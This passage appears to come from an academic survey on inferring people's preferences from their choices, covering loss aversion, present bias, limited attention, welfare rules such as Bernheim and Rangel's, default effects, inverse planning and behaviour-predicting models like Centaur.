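Suppose a woman would turn down a coin toss that would win her $110 or lose her $100, however rich she was. Under expected utility theory, she can refuse only because each extra dollar is worth less to her than the one before. Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, calculates how quickly the value of each extra dollar would have to fall.

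Because she refuses the bet, the $110 she might win must be worth no more to her than the $100 she might lose, so each dollar won is worth on average at most 10/11 as much as each dollar lost. A dollar at the top of this $210 range is therefore worth at most 10/11 of a dollar at the bottom. She would refuse at any level of wealth, so the same applies to every further $210. If she were $10,500 richer, an extra dollar would be worth less than 1% of what it is worth to her now. Everything she could ever win would be worth at most 210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 2,310 times as much as her next dollar. With a tighter version of this argument, Rabin shows that she would refuse to risk $1,000 on a coin toss, however large the prize.

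Few people are that cautious. The conclusion holds even if she refuses the small bet only below a certain level of wealth. In another of Rabin's examples, a person refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 whenever she has less than $350,000. Expected utility theory implies that, if she has $340,000, she will also refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or winning $635,670.

Loss aversion explains the first refusal more simply. If we leave out curvature and probability weighting, a dollar won counts for 1 and a dollar lost counts for λ. She refuses if 110 is less than 100λ, which holds for any λ above 1.1. Even with a λ of 2.25, she would risk $1,000 for any prize above $2,250.

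The same refusal therefore leads to two very different inferred preferences. An adviser who relied on expected utility theory would keep her savings away from any sizeable risk, while one who relied on loss aversion would accept many good investments. We could find out which adviser is right by offering her a larger bet, but not by repeating the small one, since both theories predict that she would refuse it again.

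We would still have to decide whether λ is part of her preferences or her choice rule. Rabin discusses a coin toss that loses $100 or wins $200. Many people would refuse a single toss, but almost everyone would accept a hundred together, which win $5,000 on average and have only a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money. Someone who is offered one toss a day and judges each by itself may refuse them all, and so miss a package she would have liked. Her λ predicts the daily refusals whether we regard them as a preference or a mistake.

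### Present bias

People who would rather have one apple today than two tomorrow tend to prefer two apples in a year and a day to one apple in a year. The economist Richard Thaler gave this example in 1981. The discount factor β from the previous section cannot explain it, because it makes a day's wait equally costly now and a year from now. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting adds a number *b*, between 0 and 1, that reduces the weight of everything that is not immediate:

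*U* = *u*₀ + *b*(β*u*₁ + β²*u*₂ + β³*u*₃ + …)

Here *b* is present bias and β is the discount factor, which economists usually write as β and δ respectively. There is no present bias when *b* is 1. If *b* is 0.4 and β is close to 1, two apples tomorrow are worth only about 0.8 of an apple today. If the same choice is a year away, *b* applies to both options, so two apples are better than one.

For sequences of choices, the model also has to specify what people expect of themselves. A *naive* person believes that she will be free of present bias from tomorrow on, while a *sophisticated* person foresees it. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, treat the sophisticated person's decisions as a game between her present and future selves. In each state *s*, today's self picks the action *a* with the highest value,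 random shocks aside, of

*r*(*s*, *a*) + *b*β E[*V*(*s*′)]

*V* adds up later rewards using β alone, since today's self has no bias between one future day and another. But *V* must be calculated from what the later selves will actually do, and each of them will be biased towards its own present.

Abbring and colleagues prove that any combination of *b* and β can fit a record of such choices perfectly. For each combination, exactly one set of utilities reproduces the record once the analyst has fixed the utility of one action at zero. We therefore can't detect present bias from a person's ordinary behaviour unless we restrict the utilities.

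In the previous section, we estimated the discount factor β of a man who goes to the gym by comparing days with and without an instructor, assuming that the instructor affected only how fit he would be the next day. If he may also have present bias, represented by a factor *b*, the two equations become 10*b*β − *c* = 4 and 5*b*β − *c* = −0.5, where *c* is how unpleasant the gym is. They give *c* = 5 and *b*β = 0.9. He could have no present bias (*b* = 1) and a discount factor of 0.9, or a present-bias factor of 0.9 and no other discounting (β = 1).

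Longer sequences can in principle separate the two numbers, because a reward one day away has the weight *b*β and one two days away has *b*β². With two restrictions like the one in the instructor example, Abbring and colleagues find that only a finite number of combinations fit. But in realistic amounts of data, they can estimate the product *b*β precisely but not *b* or β separately. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, Tsubota (2021) uses changes in people's choices over time to get a unique answer when they are sophisticated and have a fixed time horizon. That result must rely on some limit on how utilities vary between periods, because Abbring and colleagues show that any *b* fits if utilities can vary freely.

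Abbring and colleagues conclude that economists should look for preference reversals like the one with the apples. They also suggest checking whether people choose to restrict their own later options, for example by locking up their savings so they can't spend them.

### The office worker's preference

The office worker's snacks contain a reversal, since she mostly orders fruit a week ahead but mostly takes cake from the trolley. Let *c* now be the immediate pleasure of cake and *h* the delayed benefit of fruit, both in units of the noise, and leave out all discounting other than present bias. When she orders a week ahead, *b* reduces both. At the trolley, it reduces only the benefit of the fruit. Setting these differences equal to her log-odds of choosing fruit gives

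*b*(*h* − *c*) = 1.39

*bh* − *c* = −0.41

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves (1 − *b*)*c* = 1.80. Hence *c* = 1.80/(1 − *b*), and *h* = *c* + 1.39/*b*. With two equations for three unknowns, we can find *c* and *h* only by assuming a value for *b*:

| Present bias *b* | Cake's pleasure *c* | Fruit's benefit *h* | Difference *h* − *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
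| 0.7 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 18.0 | 19.5 | 1.5 |

For every *b* between 0 and 1, *h* is larger than *c*. So if the model is right, she prefers fruit in the long run and takes the cake because of present bias. The strength of her preference is less certain, because the difference between *h* and *c* is always more than 1.39 but grows without limit as *b* approaches zero.

We can't simply take *b* from another study, because it varies with the kind of choice. Experiments tend to find clear present bias when people choose between tasks or foods, but little when they choose between sums of money. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, choosing once two days before the work and once just before it started. Present bias was far stronger when the immediate consequence was certain than when it was risky. Cake on a trolley is immediate and certain,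 so an estimate from risky choices would probably understate the worker's bias.

A better approach is to estimate *b* from her own choices. Suppose the caterer adds a free coffee to the fruit in some weeks. The coffee gets its full weight at the trolley, where it is an immediate pleasure, but *b* reduces that weight when she orders ahead. If the coffee raises fruit's share from 40% to 64% at the trolley and from 80% to 89% in advance orders, her log-odds rise by about 1.0 and 0.7, so *b* is about 0.7. This assumes that her choices are equally noisy on both occasions. If her advance orders were noisier, the coffee would have less effect on them even without present bias.

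None of this tests the model itself. As we discussed in the first section, she may order fruit because a colleague reads the order forms. If she has no present bias, *h* − *c* is −0.41, and a benefit of 1.80 from looking healthy raises her log-odds of choosing fruit to 1.39 when she orders ahead. This model fits the snack table as well as the present-bias model does, but it implies that she prefers cake. Under the present-bias model, we infer that she prefers fruit because we treat the week-ahead choice as free of bias, and giving the long-run view that priority is a normative assumption.

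### Limited attention

People also fail to choose what they prefer because they don't notice it. Someone who picks her favourite laptop from the first page of search results might have preferred one on the second page. If we place no limits on what she might overlook, we can't infer anything about her preferences from her choices, because she may have noticed only the laptop she bought.

Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, make one assumption about what people notice. If a person overlooks an option, then taking it off the menu does not change which other options she notices. In symbols, let Γ(*S*) be the set of options she notices on menu *S*. For every option *x* on the menu that is not in Γ(*S*),

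Γ(*S*) = Γ(*S* without *x*)

She then chooses her favourite option in Γ(*S*). The assumption holds for a shopper who looks only at the three cheapest suppliers, since it makes no difference to her if a fourth supplier disappears. It also holds for someone who doesn't know she has overlooked anything.

The analyst can therefore test for a preference by removing an option that the person did not choose. If her choice changes, she must have noticed the removed option, and since she passed it over, she prefers her original choice to it. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that, under this model, these comparisons and those that follow from them by transitivity are all that anyone can infer about her ranking.

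The test can even overturn a preference that looks obvious. In one of their examples, adapted here to breakfast cereals, a supermarket fills its first aisle before its second, and a shopper visits only the first. Muesli and cornflakes are too bulky to share an aisle, and the cornflakes go in the first one whenever they are in stock, so she never buys muesli when there are cornflakes. With all the cereals in stock, she buys porridge. When the cornflakes run out, the muesli moves to the first aisle and she buys it. When the porridge runs out too, she switches to granola. The first switch shows that she prefers porridge to cornflakes, and the second that she prefers muesli to porridge. So she prefers muesli to cornflakes, although she buys cornflakes when those two are the only cereals in stock.

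The analyst learns nothing about a person's ranking without such switches, because someone whose choices are perfectly consistent may be aware of every option or only of the ones she picks. Masatlioglu and Nakajima's *Completing Incomplete Revealed Preference under Limited Attention* suggests ways to fill the gaps in the ranking. One is to assume that she prefers what she chose wherever this does not contradict what the test has shown.

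### When many explanations fit

Suppose another worker takes fruit when the trolley holds fruit, nuts and cake. When it holds only two of them, she takes fruit over nuts, nuts over cake, and cake over fruit. No ranking fits all four choices if she notices everything. Two quite different rankings fit if she does not:

- She likes cake best, then fruit, then nuts, but overlooks the cake whenever there are nuts.
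- She likes fruit best, then nuts, then cake, but overlooks the fruit when only cake is next to it.

These four choices cover every possible menu of the three snacks. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (Akgün and Gerasimou, 2026) lists every explanation of this pattern under three standard models. It uses constraint programming, which rules out whole groups of candidates by logic instead of checking them one at a time. The limited-attention model gives 11 explanations, each combining a ranking with a pattern of attention. Shortlisting, in which a person first discards some options by one criterion and then chooses by another, gives 12. The overwhelming-choice model gives six. It assumes that people overlook options because the menu is too long, so they also notice on a shorter menu anything they notice on a long one.

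The two attention models do not even support the same conclusions about the worker:

| Model | Rankings that fit, best first | What they agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Limited attention | fruit, nuts, cake; fruit, cake, nuts; cake, fruit, nuts | She prefers fruit to nuts |
| Overwhelming choice | nuts, cake, fruit; cake, nuts, fruit; cake, fruit, nuts | She prefers cake to fruit |

Akgün and Gerasimou choose among the explanations by keeping those closest to rational choice. For shortlisting, they favour criteria that compare more pairs of options. For limited attention, they compare explanations with the same ranking and discard one if another has the worker noticing at least as much on every menu and more on at least one. In the example, this reduces the 11 limited-attention explanations to the three in the first row of the table. Because the rule only compares explanations that share a ranking,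 it can never eliminate a ranking, and cake could still come first, second or last.

They also applied the models to two experiments in which members of a knitting website chose between patterns. In one, 277 people chose from every possible menu of four dresses. In the other, 336 people chose from 16 menus of five ponchos. Rational choice perfectly explained the choices of 70% of people in the dress experiment and 50% in the poncho experiment. Limited attention explained the choices of 91% of the remaining people in the dress experiment and all of them in the poncho experiment.

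These fits are less impressive than they look. When Akgün and Gerasimou simulated 10,000 people choosing at random, limited attention perfectly explained the choices of 37% of them with the dresses and all of them with the ponchos. It also gave too many explanations for each real person's choices, an average of 1,932 for the dresses before the selection rule cut them to eight. Shortlisting explained the choices of fewer than one person in ten, but it almost never fitted random choices.

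Akgün and Gerasimou compare these results with those of a cruder approach, which assumes that each person has a fixed ranking and sometimes makes mistakes. For most people, disregarding one or two choices made the rest consistent, usually with only one ranking. Among those whose choices did not fit rational choice perfectly, about 68% in the dress experiment and 80% in the poncho experiment still came closer to it than random choosers likely would. An analyst can therefore explain every choice but be left with several possible preferences, or treat a few choices as errors and usually be left with one. Akgün and Gerasimou doubt that a general rule can decide between the two approaches.

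## Which choices count as a person's real preference?

Fitting a bias model to someone's choices gives us numbers, but we still have to decide which of them describe what she wants. With a present bias *b* of 0.7, the model in the previous section puts the office worker's pleasure from cake at 6 and her benefit from fruit at 8. If her present bias is a mistake, we should compare 8 with 6, and fruit is better for her. If it is part of what she cares about, then at the trolley the fruit is worth only 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, and cake is better. Both readings predict the same choices, so a more precise estimate of *b* would not help us decide between them.

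### A rule that never overrules a choice

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to make as few decisions as possible about which choices count. They describe each choice by a menu and a frame (their term is "ancillary condition"). A frame is a feature of the situation, such as a default or the time of choosing, that may affect what people choose but does not change how good the options are. They count one option as better for a person than another if, in every frame admitted as evidence, she never chooses the other when both are available. If she sometimes chooses each, the rule does not rank them.

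This rule gives the usual ranking for a rational person. It may leave some pairs of options unranked for other people, but it never produces a cycle. If it ranked fruit above nuts, nuts above cake, and cake above fruit, a person could not choose anything from a menu of all three, because the menu would contain something ranked above each snack. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other rule can rank more pairs without sometimes placing an available option above the one she chose in an admitted frame.

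To apply the rule, we have to separate the frame from the options. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if someone else chose on the person's behalf. A red car would still be red, so its colour belongs to the option. It would no longer be true that the person chose the car at the last minute, so the time of choosing belongs to the frame.

The rule makes no allowance for random variation, so let us treat the snack that the office worker picks more often in each frame as her choice there:

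| Frames we admit | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Both | None |
| Only orders made a week ahead | Fruit is better |
| Only choices at the trolley | Cake is better |

Bernheim and Rangel give an argument for each exclusion. Someone choosing in advance isn't exposed to temptation, but she may think too abstractly about a pleasure she can judge properly only when it is in front of her. Asking her which choice to respect wouldn't settle the question, because she would have to answer before the trolley came, and her answer would be another choice made in advance.

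They would exclude a choice if the person misunderstood her options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, but this doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car. Evidence of the misunderstanding has to come from something other than the choices, such as a test of what the person knew. The office worker can see both snacks and knows what they are, so on these grounds we would keep both frames and could not say which snack the worker really prefers.

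The gaps can be very large. Suppose a woman has a present bias of 0.95 from one day to the next and does not otherwise discount the future. She can have 1 unit of utility today or *x* units in thirty days. If she could commit today, she would wait whenever 0.95*x* is more than 1. But the rule also covers cases where she gets a new offer every day. On day 29, she would accept any immediate offer above 0.95*x*. Foreseeing this, she would accept anything above 0.95²*x* on day 28, and so on back to today, when she would take the 1 unit unless 0.95³⁰*x* is larger. Waiting is therefore unambiguously better only if *x* is above 4.7. For a one-year wait, *x* must be above 135 million. Bernheim and Rangel accept that with such short periods the rule may be useful for problems such as brief procrastination but not for retirement saving. They show that if we admit only decisions made all at once, the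 best way to spend an ordinary lifetime budget is the plan she would commit to at the start.

### Relying on a model of the chooser

Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti, and separately Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant, argue that we should model how a person chooses and use that model to infer her preferences. The cereal shopper from the previous section shows why. She never buys muesli when there are cornflakes, so under Bernheim and Rangel's rule cornflakes are better for her. According to the limited-attention model, she prefers muesli but never notices it when cornflakes are in stock.

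Bernheim and Rangel could exclude every trip on which she overlooked the muesli, but that would leave no trip on which she chose between the two. They also mention treating each choice as made from only the options the person noticed. This would give the same answer as the limited-attention model, but they doubt that we usually know enough about what people notice.

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, object that the conclusions often depend on which model the analyst picks, and that choices may not show which model is right. An example is the worker who chose fruit over nuts, nuts over cake, and cake over fruit, but chose fruit when all three were available. Bernheim and Rangel discuss the same pattern, and their rule ranks fruit above nuts and nuts above cake, but does not rank fruit against cake. The overwhelming-choice model that Akgün and Gerasimou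 applied to the pattern implies that she prefers cake to fruit. It also allows that she prefers nuts to fruit, although she never chose nuts when fruit was available. A model can therefore correct mistakes that Bernheim and Rangel's rule takes at face value, but a wrong model can also overrule choices that were not mistakes.

### People who choose the same in every frame

Goldin and Reck look for a middle way that uses many people's choices. In their example, an internet company wants to use its customers' data for advertising. When customers have to opt in, 40% share their data. When they have to opt out, 65% do. Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

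- The default does not change what anyone prefers.
- Which default a customer faces is unrelated to how she would choose.
- Anyone who would make the same choice under both defaults prefers what she chooses.
- The default pulls everyone in the same direction, so nobody would share under opt-in but refuse under opt-out.

The 40% who share under opt-in act against the default, so they would share under opt-out too. The 35% who refuse under opt-out would likewise refuse under opt-in. Together they make up the 75% of customers who choose consistently, and 40/75, or 53%, of them prefer to share. In general, if a share *Y*₀ chooses an option when it is not the default and *Y*₁ when it is, the proportion of consistent people who prefer it is

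*Y*₀ / (*Y*₀ + 1 − *Y*₁)

This works even though each customer chooses only once, so we can't tell whether a particular customer is consistent.

The other 25% of customers follow the default, so we can't tell from their choices whether they prefer to share. We therefore know only that between 40% and 65% of all customers prefer to share. To narrow this range, Goldin and Reck suggest looking for something that makes people less sensitive to the default without changing what they want. Suppose that simpler privacy settings bring the two sharing rates to 45% and 50%. Now 95% of customers choose consistently, and only 45/95, or 47%, of them prefer to share. The newly consistent customers make up 20% of the total, and only a quarter of them prefer to share, so the customers who were consistent from the start were not representative of the rest.

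Goldin and Reck also applied the method to an American company that switched its pension plan from opt-in to opt-out. Enrolment among new employees was 49% before the switch and 86% after it. About 63% of employees were therefore consistent, meaning they would make the same choice under either default, and 78% of those preferred to enrol. Among all employees, the share who preferred to enrol was between 49% and 86%. If some employees reacted against the default, we would know only that at least 35% preferred to enrol.

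Any single figure for all employees requires an assumption about those who followed the default. If they had the same preferences as consistent employees of the same age, sex, race and pay, 75% of all employees preferred to enrol. If they followed the default because they had little to gain from overriding it, the estimate is 69%. The method can't detect a mistake that people make under both defaults, so someone who refuses to enrol either way because of present bias counts as preferring not to save.

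The method can't identify the office worker's preference because her choice changes with the frame. If 80% of people in her office chose fruit in one frame and 40% in the other, two thirds of those who choose consistently would prefer fruit, but she doesn't choose consistently. Goldin and Reck note that someone who thinks inconsistent people have no relevant preference could stop after working out what the consistent people prefer.

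### Is there a hidden preference to find?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise attempts to reconstruct what a person would have chosen without errors, which they call "preference purification", following Hausman. They argue that it treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell. Psychologists can explain how the shell distorts choices, but nobody has explained how the agent inside would form preferences.

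Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler ran an experiment in which some students could choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received a mug and could sell it back for the same sums. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, yet the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the first group and $7.12 for the second. Loss aversion explains the gap, but it doesn't establish whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high. Read and van Leeuwen's snack experiment raises the same problem. How hungry someone is when ordering seems a poor reason for choosing next week's snack, but this doesn't establish which snack is right.

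There is also evidence that people construct preferences while choosing. Bernheim and Rangel discuss work by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec on "coherent arbitrariness". Drawing people's attention to a number changes what they choose, but their choices are consistent with one another for any given number. We would expect this if people settle on a value using whatever is in front of them and then stick to it. Consistent choices within one frame are therefore weak evidence of a preference that existed beforehand.

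These findings are stronger evidence against exact hidden values than against preferences in general. Someone who values a mug at $3.12 in one frame and $7.12 in the other still prefers the mug to $2 and $8 to the mug in both frames. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity. Price ranks those options objectively, but there is no similar objective ranking of an apple and a Mars bar.

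*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends preference purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. We can ask which preferences would make her attitudes coherent without imagining a perfect reasoner inside her. The mug problem remains, however, because she could become coherent by valuing the mug at either $3.12 or $7.12 in both frames.

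Bernheim had already offered a different answer. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2009), he defended the rule he had developed with Rangel, arguing that it defines welfare by choice and needs no unverifiable assumptions about underlying aims. In their joint paper, they argued that choices guide us "because they are choices", not because they reveal something else. An analyst who takes this view can accept that people construct their preferences, and will have no verdict on whether the mug is better than $5. This is a good answer to the charge of inventing an inner agent, but it does not explain why a choice deserves respect if an irrelevant number produced it, and the rule gives no verdict in the cases that people disagree about.

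### Preferences and the reasons behind them

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues criticise AI researchers for assuming that preferences, even correctly inferred ones, adequately describe what people value. They call a preference "thin" because it ranks one option above another without including the reason. Values such as health, honesty and beauty are "thick", because they describe an option as well as judging it. They argue that people construct their preferences from such values, so a system that learns only the rankings may generalise badly.

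Suppose the caterer introduces a cake with no sugar. If the office worker orders fruit for her health, she may want the new cake, but if she orders it because she likes fresh food, she probably won't. Knowing that she prefers fruit to ordinary cake doesn't help us predict whether she will want the new one.

A defender of preferences can reply that utility may depend on features of the options. If we estimate how much someone cares about sugar, freshness and taste, we can predict what she will think of a new cake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much in favour of this approach but have two objections. First, some values are hard to reduce to observable features. To judge whether an action was helpful, for instance, we have to work out what the person being helped was trying to do. Second, using a single utility number assumes that a person can always trade one value off against another. Someone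 who must choose between poverty in a democracy and security in a country without political freedom may think that neither option is better, but also that they are not equally good.

One proposal is to model a decision in three steps. The person evaluates the options by each of her values, combines these judgements as far as she can, and then acts on the resulting ranking, which may be incomplete. Under this proposal, large language models could help with the first step, because they seem to have learned roughly how people use words such as "helpful".

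The first objection is easier to answer. A feature can be the result of a complicated calculation, including an estimate of someone else's goals, and Hausman's definition of a preference already covers everything that bears on the choice. The second objection is a problem for a single utility function, though not for preferences as such, since Bernheim and Rangel's ranking can also be incomplete. But we can't tell from an incomplete ranking whether the person cannot compare two options or merely chose differently in two frames. To find out, we would probably have to ask for her reasons.

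### Could brain data settle the question?

*Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Zhu, 2026) examines what brain measurements could add to the evidence from choices. Some dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. Their activity is therefore evidence about the difference between what someone expected and what she got, a quantity used in models of learning.

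Zhu proves that two models that predict exactly the same choices can still be told apart if they imply different brain signals. The analyst has to decide in advance which relationships to allow between the signal and the quantity in the model, because otherwise she could adjust the relationship until either model fitted. With suitable measurements, she might be able to tell from a scan whether the office worker orders fruit for its long-run benefit or to impress a colleague, which she could not learn from any number of snack records.

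But Zhu also shows that no data can determine which of her utilities should count. Suppose one analyst judges her welfare by her long-run utility and another by what she wants at the moment of choosing. They can agree on the entire model of how she decides, and therefore on the probability of every choice and brain signal, but they will still disagree about whether hiding the cake makes her better off.

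Zhu applies this to the United Kingdom's Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026, which bans tobacco sales to people born after a certain date. In one theory, people who start smoking have weighed the future harm and accepted it, while in another, cues such as the sight of cigarettes distort their choices. Both theories can explain why young people start, how they respond to expected price rises and why they say they want to stop. Brain data could in principle distinguish between the theories, but existing studies mostly record reactions to smoking cues in a scanner, not decisions to buy cigarettes. The government justified the ban mainly as a way to prevent deaths and illness, and used no brain measurements.

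Brain data can still help if people already agree on what would make a choice a mistake. Bernheim and Rangel argue that addictive drugs damage the brain's system for forecasting rewards, so that the system malfunctions when the user sees something associated with the drug. They would therefore exclude choices made when such cues are present. They assume that a choice based on a faulty forecast should not count, which few people would dispute. To exclude the office worker's trolley choices in the same way, we would need evidence that seeing the cake makes her misjudge how much she will enjoy it. A strong brain response to the cake would not be enough, because it might only mean that she likes cake.

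## How do generative models of behaviour work?

The first section introduced two kinds of generative model: programs that simulate a person's planning, which researchers use in inverse planning to infer preferences from choices, and neural networks trained on records of choices. Either could simulate the office worker at the snack trolley, but they work very differently.

### Simulating a planner

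*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes such a program, which simulates people looking for somewhere to eat. Their town is a grid with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. One person, Alice, takes the shortest path towards the café, but it leads past a donut shop and she goes in. The other branch is closer to where she started, so her route is poor whichever food she prefers. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop, and eats at the café.

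The program accounts for both walks with hyperbolic discounting, which is related to the present bias described earlier. A person divides any utility *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures her impatience. This produces preference reversals like the one with the apples.

Each place in the town gives some utility on arrival and some one step later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that donuts are worth 10 on arrival and −7 a step later, that the café is worth 6 and then 5, and that *k* is 1. At the start of the walk, the options look like this:

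| Destination | Steps away | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut shop | 3 | 1.10 |
| Donut shop on the way to the café | 4 | 0.83 |
| Café by the short route | 6 | 1.48 |
| Café by the long route | 8 | 1.17 |

Alice is naive, so she sets off for the café by the short route. Three steps later she is one step from the donut shop and three from the café. Donuts are now worth 10/2 − 7/3 = 2.67 to her and the café 6/4 + 5/5 = 2.50, so she goes into the donut shop. Beth is sophisticated, so she foresees that she would do the same on the short route. At the start, donuts are worth only 0.83 to her, so she takes the long route.

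In the program, a person in state *s* takes action *a* with a probability proportional to exp(EU/σ), the logit formula again, where σ is the amount of noise. The expected utility EU of an action at delay *d* is

EU(*s*, *a*, *d*) = *U*(*s*, *a*)/(1 + *kd*) + E[EU(*s*′, *a*′, *d* + 1)]

Here *U* is her undiscounted utility, *s*′ is the next state, and *a*′ is what she expects to do there. The programs for Alice and Beth differ only in the delay used to work out *a*′. For a naive person the delay is *d* + 1, as if she would still weigh things as she does today. For a sophisticated person it is 0, because that is how she will really choose when she gets there.

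People can also be wrong about the town. The program represents each person's beliefs as probabilities over the town's possible states, for example a 90% chance that the noodle shop is open, and updates them by Bayes' rule when the person gets close enough to see.

### Running the program backwards

To infer preferences, Evans and colleagues start from a walk and consider many candidate people. A candidate is a complete set of utilities, beliefs, impatience and noise, together with a type (naive, sophisticated or not discounting at all). Bayes' rule gives

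P(candidate | walk) ∝ P(walk | candidate) × P(candidate)

The computer runs the program for each candidate, multiplies together the probabilities of the steps in the walk, and multiplies the result by the candidate's prior probability. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The probability that Alice prefers the café to donuts is the sum of the rescaled results for all the candidates who have that preference.

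Given Alice's walk, only very noisy or naive candidates still have much probability. The naive ones must like the café more than donuts, but not by too much. Suppose we multiply both of the café's utilities in the example above by the same number. Ignoring noise, a naive Alice takes the observed walk only if that number is between about 0.74 and 1.07. Below this range she would go straight to the nearer donut shop, and above it she would walk past the other donut shop.

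If the noodle shop turns out to be closed, Beth may also have been walking there without knowing. If she was confident that it was open, a love of noodles best explains her walk, but if she knew it was closed, whether she likes noodles makes no difference to the explanation. The output is therefore a set of possibilities that link her preferences to her beliefs, such as "she likes noodles if she thought the shop was open". A single best estimate would hide these links.

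Evans and colleagues also gave the model three walks by the same person, who ate donuts twice and once took Beth's detour to the café. A model of a rational but noisy person infers that she prefers donuts and treats the detour as noise. Their model gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café, and the figure rises if we assume in advance that very noisy people are rarer. The prior matters because three walks are consistent with several explanations.

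They then compared these inferences with those of human judges. In one experiment, 120 people rated explanations of Alice's or Beth's walk after seeing earlier walks that suggested a liking for the café. The judges rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth. In another, 71 people saw one walk without that background and wrote their own explanations. The three most likely kinds of explanation were the same for the judges and the model, and false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation for both. Under Bayes' rule, temptation gets a lower probability because it explains the walk only for a narrow range of utilities.

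Fifty people saw the three walks, and 54% of them inferred a preference for the café. The model's 59% is close, but it measures confidence rather than a share of people. The 54% also has a margin of error of seven points, so people in general may be evenly split. Agreement with human judges does not make the inference correct, and there is no real diner whose preferences could be checked. Evans and colleagues name finding a better standard as a priority.

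### Comparing 526 utility functions

In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) knew some of the choosers' preferences because they had programmed those choosers. In their experiments, one player picks between two ways of paying herself and another player, who has no say. Each payoff is between 1 and 5. Participants made these choices in some rounds and predicted someone else's in others.

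Their Utility Bayesian Model describes how an observer learns another person's motives from such choices. It needs a utility function, and one example is

*U* = *Ax* + *By* − *C* max(*y* − *x*, 0) − *D* max(*x* − *y*, 0)

where *x* is the chooser's payoff and *y* the other player's. *A* is self-interest, *B* is altruism, *C* is dislike of being behind and *D* is dislike of being ahead. (The full version also raises each amount to a power.) The logit formula turns utilities into choice probabilities. After every choice, the model multiplies the probability of each combination of *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* by how likely that combination made the choice, exactly as in the gridworld.

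Suppose a player chooses 3 points each over 5 for herself and 1 for the other player. She prefers the equal split if *B* + 2*D* is greater than *A*, so she may be generous, uneasy about being ahead, or both. Any choice between ways of dividing a fixed total has this ambiguity. If she also chooses 3 for herself and 2 for the other player over 4 and 2, she gives up a point without helping anyone, which altruism can't explain but a *D* greater than *A* can. This is why Stanley and colleagues drew payoffs at random from all 625 possible games.

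One study compared 526 forms of the utility function and selected one with seven parameters. With nine possible values for each parameter, the researchers would have had to update almost 4.8 million combinations after every choice, so for the larger models they tracked a weighted sample of combinations. Most people put some positive weight on a stranger's payoff, but about nine times as much on their own. People disliked being ahead of the stranger more than being behind, although those predicting their choices initially expected the reverse.

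The search guards against the common error of leaving out a motive. If the function has no term for altruism, for example, generosity will show up in the estimates as dislike of inequality. But researchers wrote all 526 candidate functions and always used a logit choice rule, so any systematic mistake people make would still be attributed to one of the motives.

### Training a network on choices

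For a behaviour predictor, nobody writes down motives at all. Let *cᵢ* be the choice in record *i*, and let *xᵢ* describe everything the person had seen by then, including her own earlier choices and their results. A network with adjustable weights θ takes *xᵢ* and returns a probability for each option. Training adjusts θ to make the log-likelihood as large as possible:

*L*(θ) = Σᵢ log P_θ(*cᵢ* | *xᵢ*)

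The formula contains situations, choices and the network's weights. No term refers to a preference, a belief or a mistake.

Suppose the office worker takes fruit from the trolley 40 times and cake 60 times. If the network gives fruit a probability *p* each time, the log probabilities of her choices add up to 40 log *p* + 60 log(1 − *p*). This sum is largest when 40/*p* = 60/(1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.4. Training therefore pushes the network towards the frequency in the records, whether she took the cake because she loves it or because she gave in.

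Researchers usually report the average of −log P per choice, which is lower for better predictions. Giving two options equal probability scores 0.69. Her choices at the trolley vary so much that even the correct *p* of 0.4 scores 0.67. The correct *p* for her advance orders scores 0.50. The best achievable score for a set of choices is called the noise ceiling.

### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, the best-known predictor of this kind. Its training data, Psych-101, consists of 160 psychology experiments rewritten as text, in which 60,092 people made 10.7 million choices. One record might describe two slot machines, then list which one a participant picked on each turn and how many points she won.

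Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Binz and colleagues left those parameters fixed and trained a small set of new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. The training objective counted only the words that recorded a participant's response, not the instructions. Training took about five days on a single chip.

They trained on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested on the other 10%. They also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The table gives the average of −log P per response:

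| Test | Centaur | Llama before training | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions from a law school test | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

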